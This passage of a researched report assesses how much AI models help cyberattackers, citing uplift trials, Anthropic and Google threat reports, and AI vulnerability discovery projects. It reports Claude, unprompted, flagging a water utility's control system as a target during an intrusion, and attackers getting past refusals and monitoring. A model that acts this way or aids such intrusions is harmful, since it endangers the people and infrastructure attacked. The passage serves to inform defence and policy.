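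The attackers' behaviour changed much less than their ratings. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Searching a network for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing malware and other tools fell by 12%. These changes fit the shift Guru and colleagues describe, from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but they are small next to a rise of 23 percentage points. One possible reason is that many accounts scored just below the line between low and medium, so a small increase moved them across. The average score for each half-year would show whether this happened.

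Malware development was still about ten times as common as lateral movement over the whole year. The 6.5% of accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap comes from the scoring itself, which gives extra weight to such activities.

Guru and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (0.28) between the actors' technical skill and the rest of their score. They conclude that the people who get the most uplift are not necessarily the most skilled. The data support only the narrower conclusion that Anthropic found worrying misuse among skilled and unskilled people alike. A novice who could never have written a piece of malware and an expert who could have written it in an afternoon may get similar scores for making it with Claude, even though the novice gained much more.

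### Experiments with and without a model

Measuring how much models help people requires experiments on people, because tests of the models alone can't settle it. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of eight attack tasks that a low-skilled hacker might try, and tested whether models from mid-2025 would help when the request was split into harmless-looking pieces. Such a test doesn't show whether a beginner could use the model's answers, or could have found them with a search engine.

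*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), an early study, found no clear effect. Participants tried one hacking challenge using the open internet, then a different one using both the internet and a language model. The difference in how quickly they completed the phases of the attack was not statistically significant for novices (p = 0.34) or experts (p = 0.75). No novice completed all four phases within an hour, even with the model. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice or tiredness could have distorted the comparison, and the researchers did not draw firm conclusions.

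The best experiment so far is a randomised trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for the British government's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone tried to complete attack chains, which are series of challenges that make up a whole attack.

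Most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. Few participants completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

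The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. With groups that small, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates is around 20 percentage points either way, so the true effect on the easiest chain could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 40 points. The results give good reason to doubt that the chatbots of 2025 turned beginners into competent hackers, since beginners almost always failed at the hard tasks, but they don't show that the chatbots were no help.

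Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. The AI seems to have taught or encouraged them enough to get started. Safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half, or a fifth of everyone with AI, had to follow up three or more times.

A month after publishing the trial, RAND released results that made it look out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. Human participants had spent up to eight hours on them with a chatbot. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened mainly when a program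 froze.

This second study had no control group and no novice participants. Sperisen and colleagues infer that beginners could do the same from how little guidance Claude Code needed, which is reasonable for anyone who can install it. One model built on progress another model had already made on a target, so some of the times and costs may be lower than on a fresh system. The challenges also had no defenders, whereas a real company might notice the attack and stop it.

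The two studies differ in both the models and the way people used them, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from replacing a chatbot with an agent. This matters for judging 2025 because the trial tested chatbots, while GTG-1002 was already using a coding agent inside a purpose-built framework in the month the trial began. The trial's weak results are therefore little guide to how much AI helped the spies.

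### Whether beginners or experts gain most

Novices may have gained more than technical people in RAND's trial, but a much larger comparison suggested the opposite. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, held a three-day competition in which 1,337 human teams and 156 teams with AI agents attempted the same kinds of challenges. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the company analysed 1,078 of the teams, 120 of them with AI. Experienced teams became much more productive with agents, while less-skilled teams got weaker results. Abdullahi, in *Hack the Box*, reports that teams in the middle of the skill range gained the most from AI.

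Hack The Box did not randomly assign teams to use AI, although it calls this a controlled comparison. Teams that arrive with a working agent probably differ from other teams in skill and enthusiasm, so some of their advantage may come from those differences rather than from the AI. The company also recommends that employers train people to work with agents, a service it could sell.

Both results could still be right. A chatbot gets a beginner past the first obstacle, which helps a lot on an easy challenge. On a hard one, the user has to notice when the agent has gone wrong, which a beginner can't do. This would favour people with moderate skill while agents make frequent mistakes. Once an agent can finish the whole task unaided, as Claude Code did in RAND's second study, the user's skill matters much less and beginners have the most to gain.

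Beginners who rely on AI may also fail to develop their own skills. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's student hacking competitions. In 2026, the median time to a first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes. Kearns and colleagues argue that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. The data are observational, and the students may have changed in other ways over the six years. But if the argument is correct, a criminal who learned with AI would lose most of his ability if a developer banned his account, unless he could switch to another model.

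AI helps defenders too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 people who checked emails for phishing and 24 who looked for intrusions. With a language model's help, the first group flagged fewer harmless emails as phishing, and the second missed fewer intrusions. The samples were small and the tasks simple, but an attacker who becomes twice as fast gains less if the people watching the network also improve. None of the experiments on attackers measured both sides at once.

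### One operator and nine Mexican agencies

Within weeks, a series of breaches tested Hayrapet's prediction about less-resourced attackers. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's models to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Check Point Research attributes the breaches to a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes "a small group of individuals". Both draw on an investigation by the security company Gambit Security.

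The evidence for this attack is better than for GTG-1002 because investigators recovered a forensic record of it. According to Live Science, the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million must include duplicates, companies or people who have died.

Claude produced thousands of reports with ready-to-execute plans, specifying which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use, Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Claude at first refused to do reconnaissance, but a live attack was under way 40 minutes later, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

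OpenAI told reporters in February that its tools had refused the hacker's requests and that it had banned the accounts. Gambit nevertheless concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had helped with the breaches. OpenAI may have been describing only the requests it had detected, but its statement made its safeguards seem more effective than they were.

It is harder to say how far the operator would have got without AI. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* reports that the operator exploited at least 20 security flaws, which suggests many of the systems were poorly defended. CSIS calls the operator capable, and a capable hacker could probably have broken into one or two of these agencies with ordinary tools. Breaching nine in less than three months, with reconnaissance across hundreds of servers, would have been much harder for one person. AI seems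 to have multiplied the output of someone who already had skills, and the case doesn't show what a beginner could do.

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from a smaller part of the operation, an intrusion at a municipal water and drainage utility. According to *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, the attacker had already compromised the utility's office network when Claude, without being asked, identified a connected system as one that controlled physical equipment. Claude classed it as a valuable target and looked for a way in. Dragos describes this as an attempt to cross into the control network, not a successful breach.

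Dragos found no sign that the attacker had previously wanted to target industrial equipment. This is unusually close to a real comparison, because it indicates that without the AI the same person would probably have stolen the office data and left. It is also an example of depth, since the attacker did not need to know what a water utility's control system looked like if Claude could recognize one.

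### The hacktivist GTG-50029

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist, who worked for a month using stolen AI keys, had got inside at least 14 of them.

Claude helped with nearly every stage. The hacktivist used it to develop and test an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The exploit worked on at least four victims. Agents took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing campaigns. Other stolen material included party donor lists, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors.

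The hacktivist then built a search engine for this data, added tens of millions of records from older breaches, and published it on the dark web, where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted political movement by name. Coding agents are especially good at ordinary software work like this, and the search engine made the stolen records much easier to use against the people in them. Studies that test only whether AI helps somebody break in would miss this kind of uplift.

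Anthropic presents the case as proof that AI can turn a low-level hacktivist into an advanced threat. The results are impressive for one person, but the claim depends on how skilled the hacktivist already was, which Anthropic doesn't report. The campaign used a custom scanner for stolen keys, a framework of several agents and a way of hiding inside other customers' traffic. A beginner might have built all this with Claude's help, but so might a professional programmer with a political grudge, in which case the uplift was smaller.

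### The case for modest uplift

Jiwon Lim makes the most developed argument that uplift has been modest, in a CSIS analysis written after Anthropic announced its powerful Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Lim doesn't deny that attackers use AI a lot. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024. But most of these attacks used known methods, and Lim argues that AI has made these methods faster and cheaper without changing the type of attack.

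Part of the argument is that moderately skilled groups gain most from AI, because they know enough to check its work but used to lack the staff to operate at scale. The most capable states could already do what AI helps them do, and unskilled criminals can't recognise the mistakes in what a model gives them. Lim mentions two ransomware families with the same encryption flaws, which came from templates that a criminal chatbot had generated. CrowdStrike also assessed that moderately skilled groups gain most, and Hack The Box's results fit that assessment.

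The 89% figure is weaker evidence for either side than it looks. It counts attacks by people who use AI, so it would rise as existing attackers adopted AI even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. Lim also cites Microsoft's finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI. This comes much closer to measuring uplift because it compares the same kind of attack with and without AI, and the effect is large for something Lim calls mundane.

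Lim's use of the Mexican breaches is less convincing. Lim presents them as more representative than GTG-1002 and stresses that the operator directed every stage. That point concerns autonomy, and Lim also writes that AI let this person "punch well above" what they could have done alone, which describes large uplift. If one person with a coding agent can steal data from nine government agencies, it is little reassurance that the person was in charge throughout. Anthropic later noted that several of the most serious compromises in its 2026 cases came from operations in which a human directed every step.

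### Lone operators and the work of teams

In September 2026, Anthropic and Google both described attackers who had done more than the modest-uplift argument would suggest. Anthropic wrote that the hacktivist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had all attacked many victims in campaigns that would previously have required teams. It concluded that the main difference between states and smaller groups was now intent rather than sophistication. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* spread this claim widely but mostly relays Anthropic's account, so it adds no independent evidence.

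Google's *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026) appeared in the same week. Its main example is the six-hour credential theft by the criminal group Google calls UNC6780 and others call TeamPCP. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, the group planned, built and ran the operation in those six hours using a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* adds that the agents fixed their own technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator.

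The six hours began after the group had broken into an organisation's cloud systems, so they don't cover the whole attack. But Klein had called building the framework the hardest part of the GTG-1002 campaign, and a year later criminals put together a simpler system and finished using it within a working day.

In October, CrowdStrike similarly found that two groups with simple software around their models still broke into "numerous organizations" (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). It concluded that the main barrier to a larger campaign was now the cost of running the models rather than complex engineering. It also warned that low-skilled hackers were likely to become much more dangerous over the following year. Lim had relied on CrowdStrike for the claim that mid-level groups gain most. This may still be true, but the reason for it, that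 beginners cannot make AI work for them, is getting weaker.

Anthropic and Google both sell AI and security products, and neither has measured what these attackers could have done without a model. Anthropic's hand-picked cases show what some lone operators can now do, but not how common such operators are. Some evidence comes from outside the AI developers' own logs. Mexico Business News reports that Amazon's investigators traced break-ins on more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries to one Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services.

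Both sides accept that the attacks were of familiar kinds and that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money. But Anthropic disputes that making known attacks faster and cheaper is a modest change.

### When more of the same becomes a difference in kind

Cheaper attacks endanger the neglected targets that Manheim called "secure-by-apathy" only once an attack costs less than it brings in on average. Suppose one in 20 small companies would pay an extortionist $4,000, so that the average attack brings in $200. If the skilled labour for each attack costs $1,000, attacking small companies loses money, and it still does at $500. At $100, they all become worth attacking, even though the method hasn't changed. Anthropic describes this effect in its 2026 cases, where AI cut the cost of attacks but left the possible gains largely unchanged.

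Speed works in a similar way. If Orrin's security staff go home at six and read their alerts at nine the next morning, they have a good chance of interrupting an attack that takes 40 hours, and still do if AI cuts it to 20. But an attack that takes three hours can begin and end overnight, so the cut from 20 hours to three matters much more to Orrin than the cut from 40 to 20.

By these tests, AI probably made a modest difference to the state-linked group of September 2025, which could have found ten people to do the work and failed in most of its attacks. It may have made a larger difference to GTG-2002, the extortionist who attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month. By mid-2026, the Mexican breaches, the hacktivist and RAND's second study together make it hard to call the uplift for individuals modest, though no experiment has yet measured it with the agents these attackers used.

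This kind of uplift still has a limit, because an AI that lets one person do the work of ten gives that person the abilities of a ten-person team, and such teams have attacked companies and governments for decades without causing a catastrophe by OpenAI's standard. The argument that uplift is modest is therefore much stronger when applied to the worst single attack than to the number of attacks. It would fail for single attacks too if AI could supply something the best teams lack, such as a steady stream of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's 2026 cases already include undergraduates in Hunan who had Claude searching for such flaws around the clock.

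## AI discovery of software vulnerabilities and its use in attacks

To exploit an unknown flaw, an attacker has to find it, build a working exploit, and use the exploit on a victim before anyone fixes the flaw. By late 2026 AI models were very good at finding flaws and had become good at building exploits. There was still little public evidence of attackers using AI-found flaws against real victims.

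### How a model looks for a flaw

Suppose Orrin Marine, the invented manufacturer, uses a program that opens chart files from its customers. Each file includes a count of its entries, and the program sets aside memory for that many. A model reading the code might find that the program never checks the count against the actual number of entries. It hypothesizes that a file with a count of ten but twelve actual entries will make the program write past the end of that memory, so it creates such a file and runs the program on it. A crash in the expected place confirms the hypothesis. Otherwise, the model reads the output, revises its hypothesis and tries again.

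The crash is a proof of concept, a working demonstration that the flaw exists. Without one, a report is only a guess, and models produce many plausible but wrong guesses. The large totals that AI companies publish may include such unchecked reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), for example, defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anybody has checked it.

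Programmers automated parts of the search for vulnerabilities long before language models. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of malformed inputs and watches for crashes, while static analysis scans code for patterns known to be dangerous. Neither method checks whether the code does what the programmer intended. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), language models can compare the code with the developer's apparent intention and so find logic errors that older tools miss. For example, if a login page fails to require a second code in one overlooked case, the program doesn't crash, so a fuzzer won't detect the error. Google adds that the models still struggle with the complicated access rules of large companies.

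Turning a crash into an exploit takes a lot more work. To take over the program at Orrin, an attacker has to control what lands in the overwritten memory, so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions instead of stopping. Modern systems make this difficult. A web browser, for instance, runs code from websites inside a sandbox, an isolated compartment, so an attacker usually needs to chain several flaws together to reach the rest of the computer. Even with a working exploit, the attacker still has to find a reachable victim who runs the vulnerable version.

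A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the next. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model mainly because it could turn flaws into the building blocks of exploits and combine those into complete attacks, and less because of its skill at finding complex flaws.

### Three results from 2025

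Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google DeepMind built with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had used clues from the company's threat analysts to find a serious flaw in SQLite, a database program widely used on phones and computers. Google said that only attackers had known of the flaw and that they might soon have used it. In August the company reported a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software. The agent had found and reproduced each one without human help, and a person had checked the reports before they went out.

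In June 2025, XBOW, a start-up that sells automated penetration testing, reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports after its staff reviewed them. By then companies had fixed 130 of the flaws, accepted another 303 as valid, and marked 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as informative. The ranking adds up points for accepted reports, so a program that runs continuously can come first by submitting many of them, without matching the best human on any single flaw.

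Seven teams' systems competed that August in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The systems worked without human help once the round began, searching 54 million lines of open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. An average task cost about $152. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because the organisers have to invent them, so the real flaws are stronger evidence of what the systems can do. The contest is also the best early evidence that AI can write fixes as well as find flaws.

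None of these projects showed an AI getting through the layered defences of a modern browser or operating system, and AI models were still weak at this in early 2026. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. But when Anthropic asked the same model to turn Firefox flaws into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. The models available to attackers in 2025 were older than Opus 4.6 and presumably no better at writing exploits. This is one of the stronger reasons to think that those models could not have given a criminal new ways into well-defended software.

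### Claude Mythos Preview

That reason held for about a month, until 7 April 2026, when *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a general-purpose model described as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to CSIS, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a video program, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

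The most quoted figure from the announcement is Mythos Preview's 72.4% success rate at building exploits, which comes from a repeat of the Firefox experiment. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* describes the comparison. Both models worked on the same flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the part of the browser that runs code from websites, and Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts.

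This is a large improvement on two successes in several hundred, but it does not measure how likely Mythos Preview is to break into a Firefox user's computer. Mozilla had already patched the flaws, so the test did not measure the model's ability to find them. According to Anthropic's documentation for the model, the test also left out the browser's sandbox and some other protections, and nearly all the successful attempts relied on the same two flaws. The 250 attempts may therefore be weaker evidence of the model's range than their number suggests. Anthropic provides better evidence of range in a separate account, in which Mythos Preview chained four browser flaws together and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. By October, an unreleased Anthropic model had built five such chains in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model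 Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). The targets included Linux, and the software makers have patched the flaws that Anthropic reported.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. To give defenders a head start, it offered the model to a selected group of them through Project Glasswing, whose partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. In its May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic conceded that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing such a model, and predicted that other developers would soon have equally capable ones.

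About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* soon announced around 150 more in over 15 countries. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access. A larger group secures more software, but it also gives thieves more places to steal access from.

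### What happened to the reported flaws

Anthropic says Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can check little of this, because companies often fix flaws in their own products without publishing each one.

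Flaws found by AI are easier to track in open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of those that Claude models have found. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's first figures in a May post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with the latest.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
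| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

About one in eight reported flaws had a fix by November. That share is likely to rise, because many of the reports were recent and software makers conventionally get 90 days before the finder publishes the details. The count includes patches once maintainers release them, but Anthropic notes that users may not have installed them.

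Many news stories gave a much lower number than 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported this as the result of the whole project. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. "Glasswing fixed 217 flaws" is therefore wrong, because it omits both the other fixes that maintainers released and any fixes to the partners' own products, which neither number covers.

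Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a flaw that matched another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also misread the duplicates. It counted over 1,600 and took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. The duplicates show that Claude often reports the same bug twice, not that anyone else found it.

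VulnCheck found that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it could trace to Anthropic, and concludes that the "danger narrative" isn't adding up. But Anthropic told the software makers about these flaws so that they could fix them before criminals learned of them, and if that worked, few would be exploited. Two in 442 is also not especially low. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, out of roughly 67,000 that the industry had published by September, which is about half that rate. The two companies keep different lists and two cases are very few, so it is safest to conclude that the figure doesn't support either side.

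The quality of the findings is a more serious problem. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, only a sixth of the total, and judged 94.2% of those to be real. That figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because no attacker could normally reach the code. Mythos Preview's severity ratings are even less reliable. By May, reviewers had agreed with the rating for only 62.4% of 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical.

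People often cite the severity of AI-discovered vulnerabilities to show how dangerous the discoveries are. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports Google's finding that half of these vulnerabilities lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer over a network. If the figure is right, AI finds many flaws that attackers would want. The figure may also reflect where researchers point their models, since they have little reason to spend money searching for harmless bugs.

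### Zero-days in attackers' hands

In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit that Google believed had been developed with AI, the first such case it had seen. The group, made up of well-known cybercriminals, was planning a mass attack on users of a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password. Attackers still needed a valid username and password, so the exploit would have made stolen credentials more useful.

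The group may never have used it successfully. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that its own discovery of the flaw "may have prevented its use", and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably also hindered its use. Google told the software's maker, which issued a patch.

Google's evidence that AI was involved came from the exploit itself. The code had long textbook-style explanations, neat help menus and a made-up severity score, all typical of language models. This is convincing evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google had "high confidence" that AI supported both the discovery and the exploit, partly because the flaw was a logic error of a kind that models are good at noticing. That makes AI discovery plausible, but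 human researchers find logic errors too.

The hacktivist GTG-50029's WordPress exploit is in one way a better example, because it worked on real victims. But Anthropic doesn't make clear whether Claude or the hacktivist first noticed the flaw.

GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, Hunan province, came closest to running an assembly line for finding vulnerabilities. Two of the operators were computing undergraduates, and one had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another. The group used Claude to search for flaws in a major intrusion detection product and in network appliances, the gateways and firewalls that companies place between their own networks and the internet.

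Makers of appliances seldom publish their source code, so the group used a decompiler, which translates a finished program back into readable code. Over thousands of requests, Claude examined this code and used a store of notes on earlier flaws to form hypotheses about possible new ones. It then wrote exploit code, tried it on copies of the product in the group's laboratory, and revised it until it worked. Claude continued this work while the operators were away. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

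Anthropic described the dozen flaws as "possible" and does not report how many were real or new. The operators confirmed several unknown flaws in the intrusion-detection product in their own laboratory, and the research produced working exploits for several families of appliances. In a separate workflow, they tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at several government organisations. But Anthropic does not describe any victim that the group entered with one of its zero-days. The group targeted about fifty organisations. The victims whose systems it entered and worked in by hand were all in China, and weak or stolen passwords were among the ways in. The case is therefore good evidence for discovery and fairly good evidence for exploit-building, but it provides almost no evidence about harm from the new flaws.

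The case is also worrying because restricting the most capable model did not prevent students from running a vulnerability laboratory with a weaker one. Anthropic found no use of Mythos-class models in any of its 2026 hacking cases, so the Hunan group was working with Claude models that anyone could buy. Still, an attacker who can log in with a stolen password does not need a zero-day, and Anthropic considers exploits a smaller part of the present danger than AI's help with the rest of an intrusion. Its own cases mostly support this.

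### What the monthly counts show

If AI were helping attackers find many new flaws, the number of zero-days used in attacks should rise, and it has. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If the rate was 11 per month from January to July, attackers had used about 99 zero-days by the end of August, more than in all of 2025.

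This looks less dramatic against the longer record. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The 2023 peak came before any public model could find serious flaws by itself, so the total can change by a fifth or more for reasons other than AI. August could also be an unusual month. Chance would not normally produce a doubling if zero-days turned up independently, but they often arrive in groups because a single attack on a phone may use three or four.

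Google's count includes only the zero-days that somebody caught. Defenders now use AI to search their records for intrusions and to examine suspicious code, and better detection would raise the count even if attackers had changed nothing. Attackers may also use a flaw for months before anybody notices, so the date of first use is uncertain. Above all, a count of exploited flaws doesn't show who found them or how. To attribute the rise to AI, Google would need to know how many of the 22 flaws a model found, and a carefully written exploit may contain no evidence of a model's involvement.

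In September, Google's own analysts instead attributed the growth in exploitation during 2026 to fast use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (Greig 2026, *Google*). This is hard to reconcile with the doubling of the zero-day count in August, unless Google learned of many of that month's cases later. But it does suggest that AI may be helping attackers most with known flaws. The analysts thought criminals might have found it easier to have AI study patches and published descriptions of such flaws than to look for new ones. North Korean hackers whom Google calls APT45, for example, sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them.

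After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated, according to Otto. Counting published exploits would therefore greatly overstate the danger to PHP users. The failed exploits do little harm to attackers, but they take up defenders' time, because somebody has to work out which of the several hundred programs work.

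### Whether defenders gain in the long run

Bruce Schneier told Transformer in 2025 that defenders would gain in the long run because they can fix the flaws they find. A fix removes the flaw for every attacker, whereas an attacker's discovery is useful only until someone else finds the same flaw. He imagined that over ten years software makers would build AI searches for flaws into compilers, the programs that turn source code into finished software, and so remove most flaws before a product went on sale.

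Others largely agree. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, written for Google Cloud, deSouza (2026) expects code to become harder to exploit than ever after a "critical window of risk". The disagreement is about how long that window will last and who will be harmed during it.

The argument is strongest if the number of flaws is limited and the two sides tend to find the same ones. Firefox offers a partial test. Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws, Mozilla fixed them, and within a few months Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find another 271. Fixing everything one model can find doesn't leave code safe from the next. Defenders keep their advantage only if they search again with each new model, preferably before attackers have one as good, so their head start has to be long enough to use. Glasswing was meant to provide that head start.

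Companies like Mozilla have paid staff to handle vulnerability reports, but much of the software underlying the internet depends on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In May he spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos Preview's users had presented as confirmed, and he confirmed only one, which was of low severity, according to KIberblick. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck.

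These results may differ from the 94.2% rate of real flaws because outside firms had not checked the scanner's reports, and because a real bug is not always a security problem. Curl is also unusually well tested, so other projects may get more out of the reports. The time that maintainers such as Stenberg spend on false reports still delays fixes for real flaws. Curl receives so many reports that since late October it has asked people to post all but the most serious ones publicly.

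AI may help relieve this bottleneck, even if it also contributes to it. DARPA's contestants patched most of the flaws they found, and companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Someone who knows the program still has to check each proposed patch, though this usually takes less time than writing one.

A patch protects a machine only after it is installed. Suppose Orrin installs updates every 30 days and attackers need 20 days to build an exploit after a patch appears. Averaged over possible release dates, Orrin's machines are exposed to a working exploit for less than two days per patch. If AI cuts the attackers' time to four days, the average rises to about 11 days on the same update schedule. Four days is realistic. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust, a remote-access product, that became public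 in February 2026. Greig reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of publication and that five more groups were doing so by the end of a week. The defenders' AI did what Schneier hoped for, but organisations that updated slowly were worse off in the short run.

Attackers can move this fast because the patch helps them find the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as a roadmap to the bug. An N-day is a flaw that the software's maker has disclosed but that remains on unpatched machines, and N-days cause a large part of real-world harm. The Russian-speaking operator of exploit_agent, which Google's researchers discovered, automated the use of patches to find such flaws. NotPetya, the worst cyberattack on record, did not need a zero-day either. It spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched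 about three months earlier. An assessment of whether AI could help cause a catastrophe should therefore give at least as much weight to how fast AI can exploit a known flaw in widely used software as to how many unknown flaws it can find.

This makes it harder to decide when to disclose a flaw. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to wait 30 days before disclosing serious flaws, instead of the customary 90, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period makes sense if attackers with similar models are likely to find the same flaw anyway, but it will be hard on volunteers who are already behind.

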